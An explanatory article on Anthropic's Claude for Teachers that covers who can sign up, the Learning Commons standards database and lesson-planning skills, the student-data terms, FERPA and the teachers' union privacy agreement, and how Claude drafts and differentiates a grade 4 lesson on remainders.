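# Claude for Teachers: Anthropic's tool for writing lesson plans aligned with US school standards

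## What Anthropic launched and for whom

Claude for Teachers is a free edition of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for people who work in US K-12 schools (kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18). Anthropic launched it on 14 July 2026. Its main use is lesson planning. A teacher names a grade, subject and topic, and Claude drafts a plan and student handouts that follow the academic standards of the teacher's state, which set out what students should know or be able to do in a subject by a given grade.

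### What a verified teacher gets

Teachers who prove that they work at a school get the features of Claude Pro, Anthropic's paid plan for individuals, for free. Anthropic also added what it calls a library of teaching skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, reference files and scripts that Claude loads for a particular task. At launch, the library held two skills, one for planning a lesson and one for differentiation, which means adapting a lesson for students at different levels of readiness. Learning Commons, the education organisation that developed both skills with Anthropic, says they produce printer-ready results, including three separate worksheets for a differentiated lesson.

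The account also comes with connectors, which let Claude query outside services while it works. The most important one connects to Learning Commons' database of state standards. It also lets Claude draw on two published curricula, IM v.360 from Illustrative Mathematics and the science programme OpenSciEd.

Nine more connectors link Claude to classroom software that many teachers already use: ASSISTments, Brisk Teaching, Canva Education, Coteach, Diffit, Eedi, MagicSchool, Snorkl and TeachFX. ASSISTments produces automatically scored maths problems, Eedi writes diagnostic questions in English and Spanish, and TeachFX gives teachers feedback on the talk in their own classrooms. Drew Bent, who leads education at Anthropic, told Sarlin in *Claude for Teachers*, an episode of the podcast Edtech Insiders, that the connectors are optional and that teachers sign in with accounts they already hold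 at the other companies. A Brisk user, for instance, can write a short test in Claude, turn it into a Google form and send it to their Brisk class. As Bent described it, the offer does not include subscriptions to these products.

Finally, teachers get Claude Code and Cowork, two tools with which Claude can work through a long job by itself. Claude Code is mainly for programming, while Cowork handles files and office tasks. Anthropic's examples include giving Claude a folder of teaching materials and anonymised test results to analyse, or having it review the day's exit tickets at 4pm every school day and adjust the next day's plan. (An exit ticket is a question or two that students answer at the end of a class.)

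### Who can use it

Anthropic opened the programme to any adult staff member at a US K-12 school or district, according to its July 2026 guide, *Getting started with Claude for Teachers*. The guide named aides, librarians, special education staff and administrators as well as classroom teachers. The current wording, on Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* support page on data and terms, is slightly narrower. It lists teachers, coaches, specialists, interventionists, librarians, counsellors and "other certificated staff", meaning staff with a state licence. It is unclear whether an aide without a licence can still sign up on their own.

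Teachers outside the United States cannot join Claude for Teachers. The July guide said they could not join "at this time", and the restriction still held in late November 2026. By then schools and districts could also apply as organisations, but Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district* limits that route to US K-12 institutions too. Neither support page mentions a plan to expand to other countries.

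Students also remain ineligible. Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from using Claude. A grade 12 student who has turned 18 may use ordinary Claude under the consumer terms. Students without accounts will still read worksheets and answer quizzes that Claude writes, on paper or through a connected product such as Brisk.

### Why teachers and not students

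In its launch post, Anthropic justified Claude for Teachers by pointing to evidence that AI tools for students have had mixed effects, depending on how schools use them, while tools for teachers can improve teaching and, through it, students' results. It called this evidence "early". EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* (2026) reported that the company had cited research from Stanford. Anthropic also argued that small-group teaching and differentiation reliably help students, but that teachers with large classes and tight budgets rarely have time for them, especially in poorer schools.

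Bent was blunter in the podcast interview. He said the launch focused on educators because Anthropic has its "own concerns about AI's potential impact on students' long-term learning" and because its apps are open only to adults. The age rule probably deserves more weight than the announcement gives it. With a minimum age of 18, Anthropic could not have given accounts to more than a small fraction of K-12 students without changing a policy that covers all its apps.

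Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026) described the launch as Anthropic's entry into a race among technology companies, in which OpenAI and Google were already marketing tools to teachers. Bent told Langreo (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*, that his team has no revenue goals and cares about impact. Both accounts can be true, because a team without revenue goals can still bring in many users for the company.

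### Standards, curriculum and lesson plans

Bent also told Chalkbeat that teachers were already using AI to write lesson plans but complained that the plans often had little to do with the content they needed to cover. In the United States, several bodies decide what that content is.

States set the standards. In Washington State, the superintendent of public instruction adopts them, according to *Standards vs. Curriculum* (2024), an explainer from the superintendent's office (OSPI). Local school boards then choose the curriculum, which is the sequence of lessons and materials a school uses to teach the standards. Teachers use the standards as goals when they write units and lesson plans. Nebraska divides the work in much the same way. The Nebraska Department of Education's *Standards to Curriculum* adds that the state mandates no curriculum and that the choice can vary a good deal from school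 to school.

The grade 4 maths standard 4.OA.A.3 shows how much each layer leaves to the next. It belongs to the Common Core, a set of maths and English standards that many states adopted, often with changes. In the code, 4 is the grade, OA stands for "Operations and Algebraic Thinking", A marks a group of related standards within that area, and 3 is the standard's number. The standard, as reproduced by Illustrative Mathematics, requires students to solve multistep word problems with whole numbers, using all four operations. They must write each problem as an equation with a letter for the unknown number, check whether the answer makes sense by rounding and estimating, and interpret any remainders. Florida, which has its own standards, illustrates interpreting remainders with a school trip in which 243 students travel in vans that hold 8 each. Dividing 243 by 8 gives 30 with 3 left over,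 so the group needs 31 vans.

A state that keeps the Common Core text may still edit it. The New York State Education Department's *New York State Next Generation Mathematics Learning Standards Unpacking Document (DRAFT)* renumbers the standard as NY-4.OA.3, splits it into lettered parts and lets students write expressions as well as equations.

The curriculum, rather than any of these versions, determines which problems the class will solve, in which month, and for how many days. Two teachers can therefore both follow 4.OA.A.3 and use almost entirely different problems. A curriculum might place remainders after a unit on long multiplication and supply a dozen problems in order of difficulty. The lesson plan covers a single period, which might include ten minutes on the van problem, a discussion of why 30 is the wrong answer, a worksheet and an exit ticket.

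The academic standards in Claude for Teachers cover all 50 states, but the only curricula Anthropic names are the maths and science programmes from Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd. Anthropic counts these among "high-quality instructional materials", the usual term for published curricula that reviewers have judged to match the standards and sound teaching practice. Its phrase "evidence-based curricula, mapped to academic standards in all 50 states" is easy to misread as a promise to match whatever a school teaches from. The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude for Teachers* mentions connections to "curriculum-aligned content". In most reports, then, "curriculum-aligned" means aligned with state standards.

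A grade 4 teacher at a school with a different textbook can expect a draft that addresses the state's standard on word problems, but can't rely on it to use the book's methods or fit between the book's lessons 11 and 13 unless they give Claude the relevant pages. Following the textbook doesn't guarantee a match with the standards either, because OSPI points out that some curricula are not aligned with Washington's.

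Some teachers doubt that a link to the standards is worth much. Dylan Kane, who teaches middle school maths in Colorado, told Langreo that knowing a standard matters far less than knowing how it builds on last year's work and how to break it into manageable pieces. In his experience, language models already do this fairly well when a teacher prompts them well, but do a mediocre job when asked for a generic lesson on a standard. Kane had not tried Claude for Teachers. His criticism is fair for any tool that only prints the right code at the top of a plan, and it closely describes the gap that Learning Commons set out to fill.

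### Learning Commons and its database

Learning Commons grew out of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The initiative had worked on education technology for a decade when it renamed that work Learning Commons in a post of 23 September 2025, *Scaling Proven Learning Practices*. In the same post, it announced an early public release of the Knowledge Graph, the database behind Claude for Teachers, after almost a year of private testing.

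The Knowledge Graph stores the standards of all 50 states in English, maths, science and social studies in a form that software can read. It also breaks standards into learning components, which are smaller skills and concepts. For example, 4.OA.A.3 could naturally be split into interpreting a remainder, writing an equation with an unknown, and checking an answer by rounding. The first release had components for maths only. The database also records learning progressions, which map the standards that come before and after a given one. Sandra Liu Huang, the president of Learning Commons, gave Sarlin the example of ratios in grade 6, which connect back to the coordinate plane in grade 5 and forward to percentages in grade 7.

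A connector for Claude came out on the same day in September 2025, ten months before Claude for Teachers. The connector was an MCP server, a program that provides data to AI systems through a shared protocol, and the initiative designed it to work with any system that supports that protocol. Claude could therefore already connect to the state standards before July 2026. The launch included this connection in a free account for teachers, along with the two skills and the Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd materials, which Anthropic reserves for verified educators.

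Huang told Langreo that without such data an AI model "is guessing on those connections versus knowing". She based this on internal research by Learning Commons and Anthropic, so for now it is the makers' own finding. (The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also helps fund Education Week's coverage of education technology, which includes Langreo's article, though the paper says it keeps sole editorial control.) Much of the Knowledge Graph is open to other developers, and Bent told Sarlin that Anthropic does not want it to set Claude apart for long. He hopes every education tool will draw on the same standards, whichever model it runs on.

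### Dates and the free period

Anthropic has changed the offer several times since the launch, and older descriptions of it are still in circulation.

- 14 July 2026: Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers for individual educators.
- 21 July 2026: It added a note to the launch post that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data.
- 28 August 2026: It opened a free version for whole schools and districts, announced in Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026), and added two skills. One helps a teacher prepare for the key moments of an upcoming lesson. The other writes short checks of what students have understood, and at first it worked only for maths. Anthropic also rewrote the examples in its launch post, which had shown teachers analysing student data, so that they use anonymised data.
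- 10 November 2026: The AFT (2026), or American Federation of Teachers, and its New York branch announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency. It took effect the same day and, as reported by Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, applies to the company's existing agreements with school districts.
- 13 November 2026: Anthropic extended the free period to 30 July 2028.

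The last change, to when free access ends, is the most likely to confuse readers. Under the original terms, an educator who signed up by 30 June 2027 got at least one full year free. Those terms appear in Langreo's article, Anthropic's July guide and its August announcement for districts. The current terms set one end date for all individuals and districts. This adds about a year for a teacher who joined on the first day, whose free access was originally guaranteed until July 2027, but only a month for someone who waits until the old deadline.

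The extended guarantee covers all of the 2026–27 and 2027–28 school years. Bent told Langreo in July, when the guarantee was still for one year, that the company hoped to keep the product free after that. The extension is consistent with that hope, but Anthropic has made no commitment beyond it, so schools that build their planning around Claude don't know what it will cost in the autumn of 2028.

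## Getting an account and deciding what student data may go in

A teacher can open a Claude for Teachers account without asking anyone at school, but in most cases the school or district has to decide whether the teacher may put student work into it. Anthropic took several weeks after the launch to make this clear.

### Verification

The teacher signs in at claude.ai with a school email address, opens the Claude for Teachers page and selects "Get verified". Anthropic doesn't accept personal addresses. A company called Goodstack then asks for a document that proves the teacher works at a school. Langreo's examples are a school ID, a contract, a pay stub or a certificate. An ID is probably the best choice for a teacher who has one, since a pay stub also reveals a salary.

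According to Anthropic's July guide, verification usually takes less than a day but can take up to three days. Teachers who already pay for Claude Pro can verify on their existing account and get a credit for the unused part of their subscription. Anthropic asks teachers to verify again periodically to keep their access.

Teachers can use Claude while they wait for verification, but the K-12 terms apply only once it is complete. A teacher who uploads student work before then does so without the protections written for schools.

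A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado objected to the document check itself, criticizing Anthropic for asking educators to upload pictures of their staff IDs.

Individual teachers accept the K-12 terms themselves. If a school or district has set up its own organisation on Claude, it accepts the terms once for all its staff. Its agreement with Anthropic then takes precedence over any a teacher has accepted individually.

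### What the data terms promise

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* bar the company from training its models on what teachers submit or what Claude produces for them. The company may use any feedback teachers send about the service, so a bug report should not include student details.

The terms take the words "controller" and "processor" from data protection law. The controller decides what data to hand over and what it is for, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The teacher is the controller on an individual account, and the district is the controller on a district account. Anthropic is the processor on both. It may use the data only to provide and maintain the service, which includes fixing errors and keeping the system secure. It may not sell student data or use it for advertising, and it may not build a profile of a student unless the customer directs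 it to. If a parent asks Anthropic to see or delete a child's data, Anthropic passes the request to the teacher or district.

The controller also has duties that a teacher might not expect. If someone breaks into Anthropic's systems and reaches a customer's data, Anthropic must tell the customer within 48 hours of learning about it, and the customer must then tell the affected families. If a third party sues Anthropic over data that the customer submitted, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Anthropic's liability for most other claims is limited to the fees paid over the past year or $100, whichever is greater, so the limit for a free account is $100.

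Public schools and districts get an addendum that removes the duty to defend Anthropic where state law forbids it, but according to Anthropic's support page, the addendum doesn't cover individual teacher accounts. It is unclear how strictly an arbitrator would hold a teacher to these clauses, or whether the school would step in. The clauses are still a good reason for teachers to keep student data out of accounts their school hasn't approved.

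Teachers can delete their chats at any time. When an agreement ends, Anthropic returns the data on request and deletes its copies within 30 days. The support page mentions one exception, for data that the law requires Anthropic to keep. The full contract also lets Anthropic keep data that it needs to resolve a dispute with the customer or to combat harmful use of Claude.

Anthropic encrypts data both in storage and in transit, and its staff need more than a password to reach the systems that hold it. Outside firms audit and test those systems every year. Customers may also run their own audit once a year, normally at their own expense. When Anthropic plans to add a subcontractor, customers have 15 days to object.

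None of this covers features that other companies supply through Claude, and the terms disclaim responsibility for them. These features appear to include the connectors to products such as MagicSchool and Canva. A teacher who sends student work through a connector needs to know whether the school has also approved the other company.

### What FERPA requires and who can consent

FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, is the US federal law on the privacy of education records. It applies to schools and districts that receive federal education funds, so it covers public schools but excludes many private ones. A school generally needs a parent's written consent before disclosing identifying information from a student's record.

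One of the law's exceptions lets a school share records with a "school official" who has a legitimate educational interest in them. An outside contractor can count as a school official if it does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses the records. Anthropic's K-12 terms rely on this exception.

Amelia Vance is president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit that helps educators protect student privacy. She told Langreo that a company can't declare itself FERPA-compliant, because the law governs districts, not companies. The district has to tell the company which exception it is using, or whether it needs consent from parents. Vance said a teacher can only very rarely consent alone to sharing student data with a company.

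Anthropic has become more cautious in how it describes FERPA compliance. In July, MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government technology, reported that the company said its data agreement was written to comply with FERPA. Anthropic's current pages call the protections "FERPA-aligned" and the service "FERPA-configured". These terms are more accurate, since the most a company can do is build a service that a district can use lawfully.

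Under the K-12 terms, customers subject to FERPA guarantee that they have the authority to name Anthropic a school official, and they agree not to process student data without that authority. A district can guarantee this, but if Vance is right, a teacher who accepts the terms alone is usually guaranteeing an authority they don't have. The support page tells teachers on individual accounts to leave out identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised them to decide.

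A teacher without that authorisation can still use Claude for most planning, because a grade level, a topic, a state standard or a blank worksheet contains no information about any student. The difficulty is with marked work, class lists and notes on individual children, which do contain it.

### How the announcement changed

In its launch post of 14 July, however, Anthropic suggested that teachers give Claude attendance records, diagnostic results, student rosters and notes so that it could help identify what students needed. Rosters list students by name, and attendance records show when each one was absent. Few of the individual teachers to whom Anthropic was promoting this use had the authority to share such data.

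The tool quickly drew criticism over student data. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, told Langreo that districts were trying to get teachers to "second-guess uploading data to a third-party tool". The law firm Shipman & Goodwin warned school districts in Connecticut that their teachers might already be signing up. It pointed out that Anthropic's examples involved using identifiable student data in a tool that districts had not bought and did not manage.

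On 21 July, Anthropic added a note on district and state policies but left the original examples in place. On 28 August, it replaced them with "de-identified" diagnostics, exit tickets and notes, meaning material stripped of anything that could identify a student, and dropped rosters and attendance. Anthropic also explained in the post that using identifiable student information requires authorisation from the school or district. The district version, which opened the same day, gave schools and districts a formal way to grant it.

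Anthropic dated and explained both corrections at the bottom of the post. Teachers who learned about the product from July news coverage may never have seen them, and Langreo's article still describes uploading rosters and attendance.

### Worked example: a folder of exit tickets

Suppose a grade 4 teacher has given 22 students the van problem, with 243 passengers and 8 seats to a van. The teacher wants Claude to find the common mistakes and adjust the next day's lesson. The folder contains photos of the students' slips, a spreadsheet of scores and a page of notes. Without authorisation from the district, the teacher would need to make at least these changes before Claude sees any of it:

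| In the folder | What it can reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Names or initials on the slips | The student | Type out the answer and working only |
| Photos of the slips | Handwriting, or a name in the corner | Leave the photos out |
| File names such as "Maya R ticket" | The student | Use neutral names |
| ID numbers and hidden columns in the spreadsheet | The student's school record | Copy only the scores into a new file |
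| Notes such as "extra time" or "absent Monday" | A disability, or attendance | Delete them |
| Remarks such as "my dad drives the school van" | The family | Cut them |

A cleaned ticket might read "Ticket 7: 243 ÷ 8 = 30 remainder 3, so 30 vans", which is enough for Claude to see that the student divided correctly but forgot the last three passengers. The ticket numbers shouldn't follow the order of the class register, and any list that matches numbers to names has to stay out of the folder. The teacher can't ask Claude to remove the names, because that would mean uploading them first. If Claude reviews the folder automatically at 4pm every day, the teacher has to clean the tickets before adding them.

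Even then, removing names may not be enough. The K-12 terms define de-identified data as data that "cannot reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, to a particular person". The teacher's account already shows where they work, and Claude asks new users what they teach. Anyone who sees the account can therefore tell that ticket 7 came from one of 22 children, and each further detail leaves fewer possibilities. Suppose four of the 22 are learning English and three were absent on Monday. If only one child is in both groups, a ticket with both details identifies that child. In a special education class of six, a single detail could identify a child, such as the only answer written in Spanish.

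Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, gives an example of how separate uploads could identify a student when combined. A teacher uploads reading exercises for a group that includes students with a type of dyslexia. One student's uploaded essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher then asks the AI for a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. Together, the three uploads could reveal the student's identity, disability and trouble at home. Sparks notes that no research has tested this with student data, but studies of other anonymised data have found AI models can often identify people from background facts and writing style.

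Anthropic's terms reduce this risk by barring the company from trying to re-identify anyone and, in general, from combining one customer's personal data with another's. A colleague could still recognise a child in a file the teacher shares, and an intruder could still read what is in the account.

A safer approach is to send Claude only totals. The teacher could write that 9 students answered 31 vans, 8 answered 30, 3 wrote "30 remainder 3" and 2 left the slip blank. Claude can plan a new opening for the next lesson from those figures. It can't tell which child needs which worksheet, so the teacher would sort the students using the paper slips. In a class of six, even totals can reveal how a particular student answered.

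Creswell, a critic quoted in SAN's *Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid*, doubts that de-identification works, because "it takes so little information to re-identify". Creswell also argued that it is unfair to make teachers responsible for it. The second complaint seems right for daily use, because a teacher who de-identifies 22 slips by hand every afternoon may lose much of the time Claude was supposed to save.

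### The agreement with the teachers' unions

The AFT had already been pressing AI companies for stronger privacy commitments before the launch. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week (2026) that the companies had been slow to sign up to the union's standards because they would have to change their products. Two months later, Anthropic's launch post quoted her as saying that the company was "committing to these principles", although Anthropic had signed nothing at that point.

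Microsoft signed first, on 7 September, with its president, Brad Smith, and Weingarten as signatories. In its *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, Microsoft promised the protections to every US school district from 1 November. Anthropic was still negotiating in September, and its agreement with the AFT and the union's New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), followed on 10 November.

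The AFT has published the text that Anthropic signed, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). It is a 29-page agreement built on ten principles, and the academy in the title is a teacher training centre that the AFT runs with AI companies. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) summarises the main commitments:

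- Anthropic may use student data only for authorised educational purposes, and schools control how long it keeps the data.
- Its products must include safeguards designed for schools, and educators remain responsible for important decisions about students.
- It must explain in plain language how its products work, what data they collect and where they fall short.

The agreement restricts training more than Anthropic's own terms do. It forbids the company from using student or educator data to train, test or improve any AI model, and this includes de-identified data and synthetic data made from the originals. The ban has a narrow exception for safety. Anthropic may also use de-identified technical data about how the product runs to fix faults and improve the product, but not to train generative models.

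The National Academy for AI Instruction also published the copy that Microsoft signed, which shows in more detail how the standard works. That copy is 31 pages long and isn't identical to Anthropic's. The safety exception lets Microsoft use data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming or a security breach, and to improve the tools that detect them. Microsoft may not give students chatbots designed to simulate friendship.

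Microsoft's copy is weaker than Anthropic's existing terms on some points. It allows 72 hours to report a breach, compared with Anthropic's 48. Microsoft also has up to 180 days to delete data after a customer asks. Anthropic promises to delete data within a "reasonable" time after a request and within 30 days after a contract ends. Microsoft's copy preserves any stronger protection in a district's own contract. If Anthropic's copy has the same clause, districts would keep the shorter deadlines.

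### Whom the agreement covers

The AFT says the standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. However, the standard's opening pages bind Anthropic to the ten principles for customers that have "opted in", and require it to offer the protections within 90 days to any district that asks. Terms specific to Anthropic might explain the difference. Until that is clear, a district would be wise to ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the standard is part of its contract.

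The text covers any "educational entity" in the United States that licenses an AI product designed for education, so a district can qualify without employing AFT members.

A teacher who signed up alone, however, is not an educational entity. The definition of a covered product also requires an agreement between the company and such an entity, which an individual account doesn't have. On this reading, the agreement doesn't cover the teachers for whom Anthropic first launched the product. The K-12 terms, including the ban on training, still apply to them.

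The definition also excludes general tools for office work and software development, so it is unclear whether Cowork and Claude Code are covered when a district's teachers use them as part of Claude for Teachers.

The principles last for two years, until November 2028, unless both sides renew them in writing. Under its copy, Microsoft can leave earlier with 60 days' notice, but the bans on selling data and training on it continue permanently. If a district has added the protections to its own contract, it can end that contract over a serious breach that the company doesn't fix, and can seek damages. The academy can also enforce the standard and publicly remove a company from it, after giving the company a chance to correct the problem.

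Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, told Common Dreams that the Microsoft deal "places an unfair burden on schools". He wants laws that state attorneys general and families can enforce in court. Weingarten also wants the standard written into law and presents the agreements as a response to the lack of regulation.

### The union's ties to AI companies

The AFT is not neutral. It launched the National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025 as a five-year, $23 million project with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy is the formal party to the agreement, so Anthropic helps fund the organisation that is supposed to hold it to its promises. The AFT has also created a training module with Anthropic. The NEPC commentary mocked Weingarten for lending her name to the launch.

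Others saw the funding more favourably. Vance told Education Week (2025) that it meant more than companies' general pledges at the time because it came with a clear dollar amount. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had kept their promise not to influence what the academy teaches, though that is the union's own assessment.

The union has also taken positions that could cost its partners business. In May it called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school students. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the UFT, supports New York City's one-year ban on student use of AI in elementary, middle and most high schools. These positions make it hard to argue that the companies have bought the union's approval. But they concern students' use of AI, and Claude for Teachers, which the union has helped promote, is for adults.

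## How Claude writes a lesson plan and adapts it

A teacher can get a complete lesson from Claude for Teachers without providing student data by writing one sentence, such as "I need a lesson for tomorrow on multi-step word problems with remainders for my 4th graders." Claude then follows the steps of the lesson planning skill in order. It identifies the subject, reads its teaching notes, looks up the standard, drafts the lesson and turns the draft into documents.

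### From the teacher's sentence to a draft

Claude loads the skill when a request seems to call for a new lesson, so the teacher doesn't have to select it. Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Plan Creation* gives examples of wording that should trigger the skill. Some are direct, such as "math lesson plan" or "mini-lesson", and others only imply a lesson, such as "need to teach photosynthesis tomorrow". In July, Learning Commons described the core signal as a topic or standard, plus a grade, from a teacher who needs new material, and the sentence about remainders includes all of these.

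The July instructions also barred Claude from loading the skill for quizzes, scoring rubrics, grading or questions about a standard's content. A teacher who asks for "five remainder problems" may therefore get five problems written without the skill or any of the steps below.

The next step depends on the subject. The skill has separate reference files for maths, English, science and social studies. The maths file contains teaching methods, lesson structures for different age groups, instructions for particular curricula and a list of the documents to make. Claude must read it before drafting anything, and Learning Commons treats skipping it as a "critical failure". A music or Spanish teacher can still ask for a lesson, but the skill has no file for those subjects.

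Claude then looks up the standard. If the Knowledge Graph is connected, Claude must query it before drafting, and Learning Commons' *Quickstart* counts skipping the query as another critical failure. The query can return the standard's official text, its learning components and the standards that come before and after it.

The lookup tool described in Learning Commons' *MCP server* needs the code of a standard, and the teacher's sentence doesn't contain one. If the connector in Claude for Teachers works the same way, Claude first has to infer that the teacher means 4.OA.A.3. The database can stop Claude from misquoting a standard, but it is less help if Claude picks the wrong one. Another grade 4 standard, 4.NBT.B.6, covers how to calculate quotients and remainders. A lesson on that standard would look plausible but could leave out word problems.

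"Critical failure" is also probably less strict than it sounds, because it is a strongly worded instruction to a language model, and models sometimes miss instructions. When the Knowledge Graph isn't connected, Claude drafts from general knowledge and should add a footer to disclose this. A teacher can check for the footer in a few seconds and compare the quoted standard with the state's own text in a minute or two.

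Claude writes the draft into a single file in JSON, a text format that stores each piece of information under a label. It then makes all the documents from this file, which Learning Commons calls the "master JSON". The main advantage of using one file is presumably consistency, since a problem should have the same numbers on the worksheet and in the teacher's plan.

The format of the finished documents can vary. According to the planning skill's page, Claude provides files in its first reply and editable Word documents once the teacher confirms. Learning Commons has since changed its skills so that AI tools that can create documents directly do so, while others run the scripts that come with the skill to produce Word files or web pages. Teachers who need a Word document may need to ask for one.

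### The three documents

The lesson comes as a teacher's plan, student materials and an observation template. To see what goes into each, suppose Claude builds the lesson around this problem:

> Five classes are going to a museum. Each class has 25 students and 1 teacher. Each van holds 8 passengers. How many vans do they need?

There are 5 × 25 + 5 = 130 passengers, and 130 ÷ 8 is 16 remainder 2, so they need 17 vans. A student following the standard would also write an equation such as p = 5 × 25 + 5, where p is the number of passengers, and use an estimate to check that the answer is reasonable.

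**The teacher's plan** divides the period into phases, each with a time limit and labels that show who does what. Learning Commons says the layout should let a teacher quickly find what to do next. One phase of the museum lesson might be a 12-minute discussion. The teacher displays two solutions, one with 16 vans and the other with 17, and asks where the last two passengers will sit. Students decide in pairs which answer works and explain why.

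The plan also lists what the teacher should watch for. These "look-fors" must be things a person could see or hear in the room, such as "points to the 2 and says it means two people, not two vans" rather than "understands remainders."

Misconceptions get similar treatment. Learning Commons wants each one to have a name and three parts, and it explicitly rejects generic lines such as "some students may struggle". For the museum problem, an entry could read:

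- **What the student does:** finds 16 remainder 2, then answers "16 vans".
- **Why:** the student treats the whole number as the answer and the remainder as something left over from the calculation.
- **What the teacher does:** asks the student to draw the last full van and show who is still waiting on the pavement.

These entries are meant to come from the Knowledge Graph, which takes them from published curricula. That is better than having a model generate a list of mistakes children might make, at least for topics the graph covers.

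Finally, the plan should mark which parts the teacher must not cut and explain why. This is one of the more useful rules, because teachers often have to shorten a lesson halfway through. In the museum lesson, the teacher could drop a few practice problems but would have to keep the discussion of 16 and 17.

**The student materials** are usually a worksheet, without the answers or notes to the teacher. Learning Commons' *Core concepts* asks for at least one open-ended or reflective question and at least one task in which students explain their reasoning, evaluate a strategy or connect two representations, such as a diagram and an equation. "Leo says they need 16 vans. What would you tell him?" would probably meet both requirements.

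**The observation template** is a form on which the teacher records the look-fors during the lesson. It needs room for students' working as well as their answers, because students who give the same wrong answer may need different help. For example, one student forgets the five teachers, divides 125 by 8 to get 15 remainder 5, and correctly rounds up to 16 vans. Another divides all 130 passengers by 8, gets 16 remainder 2, and also answers 16 because they ignore the remainder.

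### Different lessons for different subjects

The museum lesson opens with a problem and spends much of its time on discussion because the skill's model for maths calls for "anchor tasks" and talk among students. An anchor task is a central problem that the rest of the lesson refers back to. Claude follows other models elsewhere:

- In science, the lesson starts from a phenomenon that students try to explain, such as a puddle that disappears, and builds towards argument from evidence. High school lessons add longer investigations.
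- In social studies, it starts from a question worth arguing about and gives students sources to examine, along with the background knowledge they need to understand them.
- In English, it follows the "science of reading", a body of research on how children learn to read. Materials for the youngest classes must avoid three-cueing, a method that encourages children to guess a word from context or pictures rather than sound it out.

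These rules limit what Claude may produce. A maths teacher who prefers to demonstrate a method before setting practice would have to ask for that, since the default is closer to the opposite.

On 28 August 2026 Anthropic added a preparation step to the planning skill and made the student materials more accessible. The announcement didn't describe either change in detail.

### What to put in the request

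Anthropic's July guide tells teachers to give their grade, their subject and where the class is in the unit. Claude may already have some of this from the questions it asks new users. It still helps to be specific. For the remainder lesson, a better request would be:

> Plan a 50-minute grade 4 math lesson for tomorrow on California standard 4.OA.A.3. We use IM v.360. The class can divide by one-digit numbers but hasn't done two-step problems. On yesterday's exit ticket, 11 of 22 students divided correctly but forgot the last few passengers. I have a projector, and students will work on paper.

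With the state and code, Claude doesn't have to guess which standard to use. The length of the period lets Claude set realistic times. The exit-ticket result is probably the most valuable detail, because Claude can use it to identify the misconception this class has, and a class total doesn't identify any student.

A detailed request also reduces the chance that Claude fills gaps with guesses. Learning Commons scores its skills partly on whether Claude asks for missing information before it starts, but the planning skill is designed to deliver files in its first reply, so it is hard to predict whether a one-line request will lead to a question or straight to a finished lesson.

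Naming a curriculum changes the draft most when the skill has instructions written for it. Claude can then follow those instructions and draw on the curriculum's lessons, activities and misconceptions, with the aim of fitting the lesson to the way the curriculum develops an idea. According to Learning Commons' *Introduction*, the supported curricula include Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd, and Claude follows general good practice for others. A teacher with another textbook therefore has to supply the relevant pages, if the publisher's licence allows it.

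Even with Illustrative Mathematics, Claude does not reproduce the whole curriculum. A school that has adopted the programme already has a lesson for most days, so a teacher there may have little reason to generate another. Claude is probably more useful for writing an extra lesson when the class needs more time, or for helping the teacher with the published one.

Claude loads the skill in the background, so the "plan a lesson" button shows almost nothing of it. In NEPC's *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, describes clicking the button, finding a single ready-made prompt, and concluding that everything else was "just regular ol' Claude". That conclusion goes too far because it overlooks the skill. But Riley also asked for a lesson on the Civil Rights Movement, and he judged the result bland and likely to go wrong for all but the most expert teachers.

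When Riley then asked how to teach the lesson in a conservative state where many parents supported Trump, Claude separated the history from current politics in its displayed reasoning. Riley objected that this was itself a political choice. He tested only one lesson and doesn't say whether he specified a grade level, so the planning skill may not have loaded. But many teachers will write requests just as short, and they would have no easy way to tell whether it had loaded.

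### Adapting the lesson into three worksheets

After finishing the museum lesson, the teacher can write "differentiate this lesson" in the same conversation. Writing "My students are at different levels" should also trigger the differentiation skill. According to Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Differentiation*, Claude can work from a lesson earlier in the conversation, in an uploaded file or at a web address, even if Claude didn't write it.

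Claude makes four documents, again from one structured file. One is a plan for the teacher that explains what stays the same and what support each group gets. The other three are worksheets for students below, at and above grade level.

The central rule is that all three address the same standard at its full difficulty. Students below grade level get more support, which teachers call scaffolding, but not an easier task. Applied to the museum problem, the rule could produce these worksheets:

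| Worksheet | Main task | Support or extension |
|---|---|---|
| Below grade level | The museum problem, with the same numbers | A diagram of five classes for students to label, and the question "Who needs a seat?" before they calculate |
| At grade level | The museum problem | Space for students to draw their own diagram |
| Above grade level | The museum problem | Students write three stories for 130 ÷ 8, with the answers 16, 17 and 2 |

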